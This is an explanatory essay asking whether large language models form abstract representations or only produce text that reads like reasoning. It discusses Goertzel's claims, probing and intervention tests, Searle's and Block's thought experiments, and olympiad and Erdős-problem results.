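# Do large language models reason, or only produce text that reads like reasoning?

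## What Goertzel claims, and what would count as an abstract representation

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and so do programs that write software and work on mathematical proofs. Much of these systems' output has the form of reasoning, with a premise, intermediate steps and a conclusion. Researchers disagree about whether the computation behind it involves anything like reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, links the question to how far people can trust AI systems and how closely they need to supervise them.

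Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics who leads SingularityNET, an organisation that builds decentralised infrastructure for AI. He helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning roughly a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, by using it as the title of a 2005 book. He thinks a language model can write text that looks like reasoning without forming the abstract representation a person would need to write it. An abstract representation, in this sense, is an internal state that stands for a rule, relation or structure, stays the same when surface details change, and helps produce the answer.

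### How a language model turns text into text

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, so the numbers at "Maria" can affect the numbers at "she" later in the sentence. A second operation then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The network uses the output of the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token.

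The network takes tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and computes $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. Training uses trillions of tokens of real text and adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while it handles a particular input.

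The computer scientist David Bau told Persuasion that researchers call the pattern of neuron firings that an input creates the "representation". This is a much weaker notion than an *abstract* representation, because any input creates such a pattern. The dispute is over whether parts of the pattern stand for rules and relations.

After this first training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many also train it to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before the final answer. A reasoning model is an LLM that has had a lot of this training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and its weights are adjusted to favour attempts that score well. Writing out intermediate results helps because one pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed number of sequential steps,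 but a written result becomes input that the next pass can build on.

Opinion on whether reasoning models actually reason has shifted more than once. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) recounts how a team at Apple called their reasoning an illusion, how such models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and how research from the Santa Fe Institute soon reopened the question.

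### The argument and its three claims

Goertzel made the argument in a 2025 interview, and his spoken wording is muddled. The contrast with a person, the remark that a model learns from pairs of knowledge and text, and the phrase "RAM state" are his. The order of the steps below and the two inferences, at steps 2 and 5, are reconstructions.

1. A person can hardly describe an abstract representation without forming one.
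2. So when a person writes such a description, the text is good evidence that the person has the representation.
3. An LLM learns from a vast number of pairs, each made of some knowledge and the text that people wrote to express it.
4. A system that learns from such pairs can produce the description without holding the representation in its "RAM state".
5. So when an LLM writes the same description, the text is not good evidence that the LLM has the representation.

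RAM is a computer's working memory, and the closest thing to it in an LLM is the activations. This reading of "RAM state" is also a reconstruction, but it is useful because researchers can record and examine a model's activations.

The premise about people needs its "hardly". A student can recite a proof by rote, and the teacher finds out by asking about a case the textbook left out. Even for people, then, a single piece of text is fairly weak evidence, and most of the support comes from good answers to questions that nobody could have prepared for. (How consistently people themselves reason from abstract rules is a further matter, with its own experiments.)

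Goertzel's argument depends more heavily on step 4. He claims that a person goes from knowledge to representation to text, while a model learns to go directly from knowledge to text. Next-token training doesn't require a model to form the representation, but it doesn't prevent it either, and doing so may sometimes be the most efficient way to predict the text. Suppose a puzzle ranks ten people by height, with names drawn from a stock of a thousand. There are about $10^{30}$ such rankings. Training sets contain trillions of tokens (more than $10^{12}$), so no model can have stored more than a tiny fraction of the possible puzzles with their answers. A model that does well on new ones must be computing something, which could be an ordering of the ten people or a shortcut that happens to give the same answers. The argument alone can't settle which. Goertzel's argument resembles John Searle's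 Chinese Room, the thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, but Goertzel also makes a claim about activations that experiments can check.

Goertzel makes three claims that are easily confused. The *evidential claim* is that text that reads like reasoning does not show that an abstract representation was used to produce it. The *factual claim* is that LLMs mostly produce such text without one. The *architectural claim* is that improving or enlarging LLMs will not fix this, and that a system needs other components.

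The five steps support only the evidential claim. They show at most that a model *could* write the description without the representation, not how often this happens. The evidential claim could therefore be true even if networks contain many abstract representations. The factual claim could also be true of today's LLMs while the architectural claim is false, if a larger model or a different training method would produce the missing representations.

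### What Goertzel wrote in 2023

Goertzel's fullest written account of the position, *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), predates the interview. In it, he examined the chatbots of mid-2023 as cognitive systems and asked, among other things, whether they build world models. He defines a world model as a part of a cognitive system whose own parts map onto the parts of some real system, so that the key relationships between the real parts have counterparts in the model. On a railway map, for example, dots correspond to stations, and stations that are neighbours on the line have neighbouring dots.

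He then concedes that transformers (the type of network behind nearly all LLMs) can learn world models that nobody programmed into them. One of his examples is a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and formed an internal picture of the board. Another is a set of experiments on directions and colours. In the direction experiments, researchers teach a model what "north" and "east" mean in a simple grid world, then test whether it can work out "south" and "west", or whether it can still pick out "left" after they rotate the grid. These tests succeeded, and Goertzel concludes that current transformers learn "some form of implicit abstract representation" and do more than memorise surface details.

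His reservation is that these are toy domains. An Othello board has 64 squares, and a large collection of games covers the relations between them thoroughly. The real world has far more parts, and even an enormous body of text covers only some of the relations between them. He writes that ChatGPT's representations of the real world tend to be "not-quite-cross-consistent patchworks of fragmentary representations". He grants that people sometimes make do with patchworks too, but thinks ChatGPT does so in many cases where a person would build a complete representation. His factual claim is therefore one of degree, and it depends on the domain. He introduces the patchwork idea with the word "intuitively", and in 2023 he was inferring it from the chatbots' mistakes, without measurements from inside ChatGPT.

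Goertzel reports that ChatGPT would often correctly describe how to solve a certain kind of equation and then get a specific example wrong, although it could do all the elementary operations involved. This mistake bears most directly on his argument, because one would expect a working representation of the procedure to guide the execution as well as the description. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT lacks such a representation, since people who understand a method also make mistakes when they apply it, but the kind of mistake matters. In one solution that Goertzel reproduces, the model chose a sound approach, wrote a correct first equation and then concluded that the greatest common divisor of $n$ and 18 was 5, which does not divide 18. A tired student might miscopy a digit but would be unlikely to accept that result.

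Examples like these go out of date quickly. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord asked GPT-4 for an integer $n$ such that, if $n$ is prime, then every positive integer is prime. Any non-prime, such as 4, works, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. GPT-4 failed, although it could recite the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes. Goertzel notes in the same paper that by September, GPT-4 with a code-running plugin got it right. He expected this, and asked readers to look at the pattern of successes and confusions across the whole class of systems. That is reasonable, but it makes the factual claim hard to test unless somebody says in advance which failures should persist. He did make one such forecast, that no variation on transformers would reach the level of PhD research in complex multi-step reasoning, but the new mathematics of 2025 and 2026 casts serious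 doubt on it.

Two months after the paper, Goertzel took a more moderate position on a podcast. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, he describes LLMs as mainly a huge, well-indexed library of surface patterns, but adds that they do sometimes abstract, and occasionally do it better than anything before them. He gives an example from his work with a colleague, Greg Meredith. They had invented a "directional derivative" for data structures, an obscure idea that he believed to be new. He gave GPT-4 the definition and asked whether the usual rules of calculus held for it, and GPT-4 worked out the theory competently. It got the second derivative wrong, and after he explained why, it gave a different version. Goertzel took this as evidence that the model could work out the consequences of an original idea in advanced mathematics, though it had not supplied the idea itself. Doing that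 for an unfamiliar definition is hard to do by looking things up, so the example fits poorly with his description of LLMs as a library.

In 2023, the case for the architectural claim rested partly on compounding error. Goertzel argued that if any step in a long argument is plausible nonsense, the steps after it are probably useless. If each step is sound with probability $p$ and errors are independent, an argument of $n$ steps is sound with probability $p^n$. At 95 per cent per step, a twenty-step argument is sound about 36 per cent of the time, and a hundred-step argument needs roughly 99.9 per cent per step to be sound 90 per cent of the time. A model could therefore improve noticeably for users and still fall well short of what research needs. The argument's weakness is its assumption that errors are never corrected. The formula doesn't apply to a model that checks its work and corrects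 its mistakes, or hands each step to a proof checker.

He also limited the claim to what is practical with realistic amounts of computing power, and to chatbots and systems that have an LLM at the centre, even if the LLM can use tools such as a calculator. The claim did not cover future networks with radically new elements. On the podcast he named some such networks that he thought might work, such as transformers with many more feedback loops. He suspected that people learned to abstract because they had bodies and goals, since an animal that could anticipate a new kind of attack would outlive one that could anticipate only the old kinds.

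### The position in 2026

Goertzel still makes the architectural claim, but his reasons for it have changed. In the 2026 podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Shapira that he stands "in the middle" between people who regard LLMs as a dead end and people who expect scale and a few additions to be enough. He sees an LLM as a valuable component, an "amazing knowledge oracle" that plugs into the main cognitive loop of some other system. He says LLMs lack grounding in observed reality, several kinds of memory, creativity, and the ability to keep learning after training. He emphasizes the last of these. Developers freeze a model's weights after training because further training tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, whereas a brain learns and acts at the same time. He acknowledges that companies already attach memory stores, code interpreters and proof checkers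 to their LLMs, but says this doesn't go far enough.

Goertzel gives a longer list in a post from the same year, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. He calls for memory that persists across episodes, a system that models itself, and reasoning machinery that can combine basic operations into new behaviour and inspect its own intermediate steps. The 2023 idea of a patchwork appears there only in his remark that transformers waste resources because their internal representations store many slightly different copies of the same thing. A commenter objected that coding agents such as Claude Code already do much of what he asks, since they write a program, run it, look at the result and revise. The commenter added that people work in much the same way, on paper, because nobody has a reasoning engine in the head to inspect.

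Most of the 2026 list has little to do with abstract representations. A system could represent rules and relations well and still forget everything overnight, as some people with amnesia do. The architectural claim is now broader than the factual claim that once supported it, so evidence about what LLMs represent can bear on only part of it.

A result from September 2026 bears on Goertzel's claim about memory. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, a research society that Goertzel leads, collects test scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. One test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to infer the goal and how things behave, with no instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Goertzel was evidently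 right that memory matters, but the adapter preserved the LLM's own state and kept the LLM at the centre of the system.

Later that month he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. A mathematician who says this is conceding a lot about the program's competence, whether or not it has a creative spark.

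Goertzel also has a stake in the answer. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents the system he is building as an alternative. Its central component is a large network of linked symbols that can rewrite itself, and an LLM may serve as a peripheral component. In his 2026 post, he calls for partners and capital for a new organisation that will develop Hyperon. This doesn't make his criticisms wrong, but the most direct support for the architectural claim would be a Hyperon system that succeeds where LLM-centred systems fail. In 2023 he told Rutt that the software did not yet run at the scale needed to confirm or refute the idea.

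### Four tests of an abstract representation

To replace impressions with evidence, researchers need to say what they expect to find. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for calling an internal state a representation: it carries information about something, helps to cause behaviour, and mirrors the structure of the thing it represents. Four tests apply such conditions in experiments. They can be illustrated with a model that reads "Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl" and answers questions about the three people.

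*It can be read from the activations.* Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. They run thousands of height puzzles through the model, record the activations, label each record with the tallest person's position in the text, and train the probe on some of the records. Then they test it on the rest. A simple probe multiplies the list of activations $h$ by a table of numbers $W$, adds a constant $b$, and picks the option with the highest score in $Wh + b$. The probe should be simple because an elaborate one might solve the puzzle itself from traces of the words. Even if a probe finds the information, the model may not use it. Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show that probes can detect when a model is making things up, but that the model itself doesn't use that signal.

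*It survives a change of surface detail.* A probe trained on Anna, Ben and Carl should still work, without retraining, on names that are new to the model, on a different sentence order, and ideally on age or weight instead of height. If each version needs its own probe, the model probably has several separate representations.

*Changing the representation changes the answer.* An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers might overwrite the part of the activations that seems to encode the order with the corresponding part from a puzzle where Ben is tallest, then let the model finish. If the model uses this order to answer, its answer should switch from Anna to Ben. The answer has to change to Ben specifically, and unrelated abilities should stay intact, because random damage to a network also changes its output.

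*It combines with others in new cases.* If the model is told that the tallest person enters first and that whoever enters first pays, it should say that Anna pays. Goertzel's 2023 paper gives a harder example from his collaborator Alexey Potapov, which is to work out how a spaceship can use a planet's gravity to change course, from basic facts about spaceships and gravity alone. An image generator can draw a cat-dragon by blending what cats and dragons look like, but blending pictures can't produce the manoeuvre.

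Some of the tests are easier to pass than others, and a negative result on the first proves little, because the model may hold the information in a form the probe cannot read. Success in a small domain that training text covers thoroughly would not contradict Goertzel, who conceded as much in 2023. Evidence against the factual claim would have to show that a model's representations stay consistent from one question to the next in domains that training text covers thinly. Evidence for it would be failures on the second, third and fourth tests across many domains, alongside fluent, correct-sounding explanations. Evidence for the architectural claim would have to show a trend in which failures persist through larger models and new training methods but disappear when other components take over.

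### Three accounts of how models answer

A model might reach a right answer in any of three ways. On the *recall account*, it retrieves or lightly edits stored examples. On the *local-rules account*, it applies many narrow rules of thumb that do not form a consistent whole, much like Goertzel's patchwork. On the *abstraction account*, it uses the same abstract representations for many different inputs.

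All three accounts predict that a model will solve the puzzle about Anna, Ben and Carl. Short puzzles of this kind are common in training text, so a correct answer is almost no evidence about which account is right. The obvious next test is to use invented words, as in "A wug is taller than a dax. A dax is taller than a blick." A correct answer here weakens the recall account only somewhat, because putting a new word into a stored template counts as light editing. It doesn't weaken the local-rules account, because the rule "the tallest is whoever never comes right after *than*" gets both puzzles right without representing height or order.

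To detect that rule, one has to change the structure of the problem. In "Ben is shorter than Anna. Ben is taller than Carl", Ben is the only name that never follows "than", but Anna is the tallest. Another test uses a relation that is not transitive. If Anna admires Ben and Ben admires Carl, we can't tell whether Anna admires Carl, but a model that habitually links the first name to the last may say she does.

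| Change to the puzzle | Recall account | Local-rules account | Abstraction account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words, same sentences | Right if a stored template fits | Right | Right |
| "Shorter" mixed with "taller" | Right only near stored examples | Wrong wherever the rule misfires | Right |
| "Admires" in place of "is taller than" | Depends on stored examples | Often draws a false conclusion | Draws no conclusion |
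| Many questions about the same people | Answers may conflict | Answers may conflict | Answers agree |
| Intervention on the internal order | No order to find | At most some answers change | All related answers change together |

The predictions are less clear-cut in practice. A model with a good representation of order may still lose track of forty names, as a person would, so errors on long puzzles do not by themselves refute the abstraction account. The local-rules account can fit almost any pattern of right answers if enough rules are added, so its proponents need to specify where the rules will fail. A single model may well recall capital cities, use rules of thumb for spelling and hold a real ordering for heights, so a finding about one task does not carry over to another without further evidence.

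## Searle's room and Block's lookup table: does the inner process matter?

Someone who only wants to know whether Anna is taller than Carl needs the right answer, however the model reached it. But predicting the model's next answer requires knowing about the process, because two processes that have given the same answers so far may give different answers to a new question. Philosophers have asked a harder question, whether one system could be reasoning and another not even if both would give the same answers to *every* question. The two best-known arguments that inner workings matter are thought experiments from the early 1980s.

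### The Chinese Room

John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* introduced the Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him a story in Chinese and questions about it. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

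According to the "systems reply", the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply argue that his head might then contain two systems, one that speaks English and one that runs on the memorised rules, and that the second could understand Chinese even if the first didn't. No experiment has settled whether it would.

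Searle left open what the rulebook contains, but Goertzel's argument depends on it. Suppose the people outside pass in the puzzle about Anna, Ben and Carl. One rulebook might list the puzzle with its answer. Another might have the man write the three names on a strip of paper, rearrange them as he works through the sentences, and copy out the name at the top. The strip then orders the names by height. The same method works for any names, and swapping two names on the strip would change the answer to match. The second room therefore contains an abstract representation, whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Searle's argument applies equally to both rooms.

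### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose inner workings are fully specified. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous, but it is finite because English has a finite number of words. Block imagined a team of programmers with unlimited time who pick out every conversation in which the second party always responds sensibly, and record them all on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

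Block defended a view he called psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. He thought Martians who reasoned by quite different methods from ours would still be intelligent, but a machine that only searches a tape would not, because it lacks the necessary "richness". Block couldn't define this richness, but he suggested it might involve applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, which is close to what Goertzel says LLMs lack.

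Block also tells of a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so he seems to play brilliantly on both. The grandmasters do the thinking for him, just as the programmers who wrote the conversations did it for Block's machine. On Goertzel's view, much of an LLM's apparent reasoning was likewise done by the people who wrote its training text. But Block thought the machine was unintelligent because its processing was so simple, not because its thinking was borrowed. In his view, a machine whose tape of conversations came into existence by a cosmic accident would be no more intelligent.

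Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the consensus among philosophers is that such a machine would not be intelligent. Michael Pelczar disagrees, arguing in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that any system whose outputs depended on its inputs exactly as your brain's do would have the same thoughts and beliefs as you, whatever happened in between. Even if he is right, the machine has no abstract representation of height. Its place on the tape depends on every word typed, so nothing in it stays the same when the names or the wording change. Block's case therefore supports the evidential claim in principle, because an hour of flawless argument could come from a process that involves no reasoning.

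### How large the table would have to be

Block considered the objection that his machine is physically impossible. He cited an estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go $10^{1500}$ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. That reply is fair, but an explanation of how an actual LLM works has to take its size into account.

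Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible prompts of 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} = (5 \times 10^4)^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store by training small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Their largest models had 1.5 billion weights, but if the figure holds at a trillion weights, a model of that size can store about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ bits, or 450 gigabytes. Even if each answer took up a single bit, the model could store answers to fewer than one prompt in $10^{81}$.

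This comparison is too easy, since nearly all of the $10^{94}$ prompts are gibberish. Block's figure of $10^{15}$ sensible sentences is fairer, and it still comes to almost 280 sentences for every bit of storage, counting only the first line of a conversation. Models can't even store most of their training text word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text fills about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store less than 4 gigabytes. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to learn reusable patterns.

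So no LLM can be a complete lookup table, and recall can't explain all of an LLM's answers. It may still explain many of them. LLMs sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text, and Millière and Buckner point out that a test's questions may have been in a model's training data.

Size is a much weaker objection to the local-rules account, because a short rule can replace a vast table. The rule "the tallest is whoever never comes right after *than*" correctly answers about a billion three-person puzzles in the standard wording, if the names come from a list of a thousand. Block thought that a more practical machine might combine a fairly small store of conversations with "a bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords such as "father" and replying with a stock question. He expected such tricks only to postpone the explosion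 in size, but perhaps for long enough to match ordinary human conversation.

Some critics of LLMs suggest that they work by approximate retrieval, something between a lookup table and a set of rules. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with an English-French translator that groups words by the pairs of letters they contain. "Kitty" was not in its training data, but the word shares three letter pairs with "kitten", so the translator correctly gives *chaton*. Yetman replies that these groups are themselves learned representations of the input. They are, but they represent only its spelling. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten", so if it had been missing from the training data too, the translator might well have given *chaton* for it as well. LLMs could therefore use representations, as Yetman argues, and still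 often lack abstract ones, as Goertzel argues.

### The case for judging by behaviour

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends judging by output alone. We don't inspect people's neurons before we call them intelligent. He also argues that a system can be both predicting the next word and reasoning, just as a person can be both firing neurons and writing an essay. This is a good answer to people who dismiss LLMs merely by describing how they produce text.

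Rapaport still denies that current LLMs are intelligent. He thinks they satisfy "credulous" judges, who chat casually, but not "incredulous" ones, who probe for particular abilities. He thinks they lack, among other things, a world model that they actually use and a reasoning module behind their inferences. A judge who sees only output can't check for either directly. Rapaport's view is therefore consistent only if their absence eventually leads to bad answers, which makes it a prediction about behaviour.

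In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further and answer yes. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, their university, they assess LLMs much as we assess people, by looking at increasingly demanding evidence. The first tier is ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judge that leading LLMs have reached the first two. They also argue that mistakes don't disqualify a machine, since people have false memories and biases too.

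Johnson's account also mentions a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because ELIZA had no intelligence, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Solving difficult problems that are new to the model is much better evidence.

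The dispute depends largely on whether the same performance shows as much about a machine as it does about a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a reason to think it doesn't. In people, skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but a model might solve the puzzles without having those abilities. By the same reasoning, a mistake that would show incomprehension in a person may not show it in a model. The first point supports Goertzel's evidential claim, but the second weakens his use of ChatGPT's stranger errors, such as the greatest common divisor of 5.

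Behaviour can still be strong evidence if the questions are varied enough. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An LLM can't have memorised an answer to every possible follow-up question, as the counting argument shows. Follow-ups can also reveal that a model is relying on a particular rule of thumb, but ruling out every possible collection of such rules from behaviour alone is much harder.

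### Explanations that only look like inference

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a case against LLMs close to Goertzel's. They focus on abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a possible cause, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In inference to the best explanation, the person also considers a sprinkler, and accepts whichever cause better explains everything they can see. They argue that LLMs have a "stochastic" core, meaning that they choose words by learned probabilities, and only appear to perform abduction. Articles and forums are full of the results of people's inferences, and models learn to reproduce the pattern.

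They imagine a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick oil, and ends with "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation". This sounds like the result of weighing evidence, but there was hardly any to weigh, since the user has described nothing except the cold. The example shows what an empty explanation would look like, but because it is invented, it can't show how often models produce one.

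Their central argument has a gap, because knowing that a model outputs probabilities for the next word tells us what form its answers take but not how it computes them. Yetman makes this distinction about earlier critics who called LLMs "stochastic parrots". A doctor who puts the chance of flu at 70 per cent also gives a probability, and she may have reached it by comparing explanations.

One of the five objections that Floridi and colleagues answer is that LLMs infer nothing, so comparing their output with abduction gives the models too much credit. The researchers reply that they are comparing only the form of the text. Another objection is that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. Floridi and colleagues reply that the models have seen many similar examples and may fail when the format changes. That may be true of a given test, but they don't say which successes would count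 against their view, so they can explain away any result. Much of their evidence also comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

A third objection is that LLMs know nothing about causes. Here they concede that models have absorbed a vast amount of causal knowledge from text, though without any experience of the world. They answer critics who find LLM output too incoherent to resemble explanation by saying that it has improved with scale and broader data, and that nothing else extraordinary has been added. This overlooks the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, which goes beyond imitating typical text.

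The last objection is that other kinds of model might do better. They answer that reasoning models still work by completing text, and that if a future model needed an added "abduction engine", this would prove their point. That would be true if engineers had to build the engine separately, but not if training produced one inside the network.

Checking whether the explanation changes with the evidence is a better test than judging its form. If the user adds that the starter motor turns the engine at its normal speed, a weak battery is no longer a good explanation, and the model should suggest a problem with the fuel or the spark instead. Car forums cover that case too, so a stricter test would use an imaginary machine whose workings the prompt describes.

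### What Goertzel's argument needs

These debates conflate several things a system might have or lack. *Reasoning* here means using abstract representations to reach an answer. *Understanding* usually means grasping what the words mean. *Grounding* is a connection, through perception or action, between words and the things they refer to. *Consciousness* means having experiences.

Goertzel's argument about text and abstract representations requires a system to have and use the right representations, but not to be grounded or conscious. A system can work out that a wug is taller than a blick without ever having seen either, so it can reason about their order without grounding. The strip of paper in Searle's room keeps the names in order without being conscious of anything. Yetman also separates representation from understanding, and notes that many of people's representations are unconscious.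 Goertzel does complain that LLMs lack grounding, but as part of his case for a different architecture. If "understanding" means only having and using the right abstract representations, his argument requires understanding, but it doesn't require the inner grasp of meaning that Searle's man lacks.

Block's machine supports only the evidential claim of Goertzel's three, and only in principle, because the table would have to be so large. Neither thought experiment bears on the factual or the architectural claim. The counting argument shows that recall can't be the complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out the local-rules account or the abstraction account.

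## Olympiad medals and new proofs in mathematics

In his 2025 interview, Goertzel discussed a result that seems to count against his view. That July, Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini, had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. There were 630 contestants from 110 countries, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* The problems are new each year, so a model can't look up the answers, and a lucky guess earns little because contestants have to write complete proofs.

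Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and graders award up to seven points per problem. Google DeepMind announced that Deep Think had read the official problems and written its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they used for students and gave full marks on five problems, for 35 points out of 42. Google had also given the model good solutions to other problems and some general tips, material that students can't bring with them. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems, according to three former medallists whom OpenAI asked to grade its work.

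Both models missed problem 6. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and column keeps exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles, but a much less obvious pattern takes only 2,112. OpenAI's model gave no answer at all, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

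Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals gave little information about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was far harder. That is a fair point about difficulty, but the soundness of the proofs matters more for Goertzel's argument, because a few months earlier such proofs were usually unsound.

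In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems of that spring's US olympiad within hours of their release. Human experts marked the full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 per cent, and every other model scored under 5 per cent. Some of these models did well in contests that ask only for a final number. The failed proofs had the layout and confident tone of real ones, so those features are poor evidence of sound reasoning.

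The improvement between spring and summer counts against the architectural claim, since both companies described their olympiad systems as language models, but it doesn't show that the new models were inventive. Epoch AI tested the public version of Deep Think in a study commissioned by Google, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and found that it used background knowledge better and computed more precisely, but showed "limited creativity". A model that knew many olympiad techniques and applied them carefully might solve five problems out of six without having an idea that was new to mathematics.

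### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an OpenAI model did produce such an idea, for a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to place $n$ points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until one of its longer steps had length 1. On an ordinary grid, the steps of length $\sqrt{65}$ are $(\pm 1, \pm 8)$, $(\pm 4, \pm 7)$ and the same with the coordinates swapped, 16 in all. Each point well inside the grid therefore has 16 partners at that distance, which makes about $8n$ pairs. There are so many steps because $65 = 5 \times 13$, and both primes split into factors once we allow numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $i^2 = -1$:

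$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i).$$

Picking one factor of each gives $(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i$ and $(2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$, which are the steps $(4,7)$ and $(8,-1)$. Another prime of this kind doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid has to be larger. The best trade-off gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, and the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation, and most experts believed him.

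The model disproved the conjecture by using larger number systems called number fields. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) give a shortened version of the argument. In the fields it uses, each number corresponds to a list of $f$ complex numbers, and the familiar $a+bi$ is the case $f=1$. The construction takes a regular lattice of these lists, keeps those whose entries all have size at most $R$, and plots only the first entry of each as a point in the plane. A "step" is now a lattice element whose entries *all* have size exactly 1. Adding a step to a list moves its plotted point by exactly 1 and increases the size of every other entry by at most 1, so any list that isn't too near the limit $R$ stays in the collection.

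The gain comes from letting $f$ grow. The construction produces $N \le A^f$ points, and twice the number of unit distances among them is at least $(cA)^f$, where $A$ and $c$ do not depend on $f$. Hence

$$2 \times \text{(unit distances)} \;\ge\; (A^f)^{1+\log c/\log A} \;\ge\; N^{1+\log c/\log A}.$$

If $c$ is greater than 1, the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount however large $N$ becomes, which Erdős thought impossible. This requires enough steps to make up for the lists near the limit, whose steps lead out of the collection. The model got enough steps by using a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. The theorem gives infinite towers of ever larger fields whose lattices don't become too sparse, and in which chosen primes keep splitting into as many factors as possible, much as 5 and 13 did above. In the shortened version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6 \times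 10^{-38}$, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised this to 0.014.

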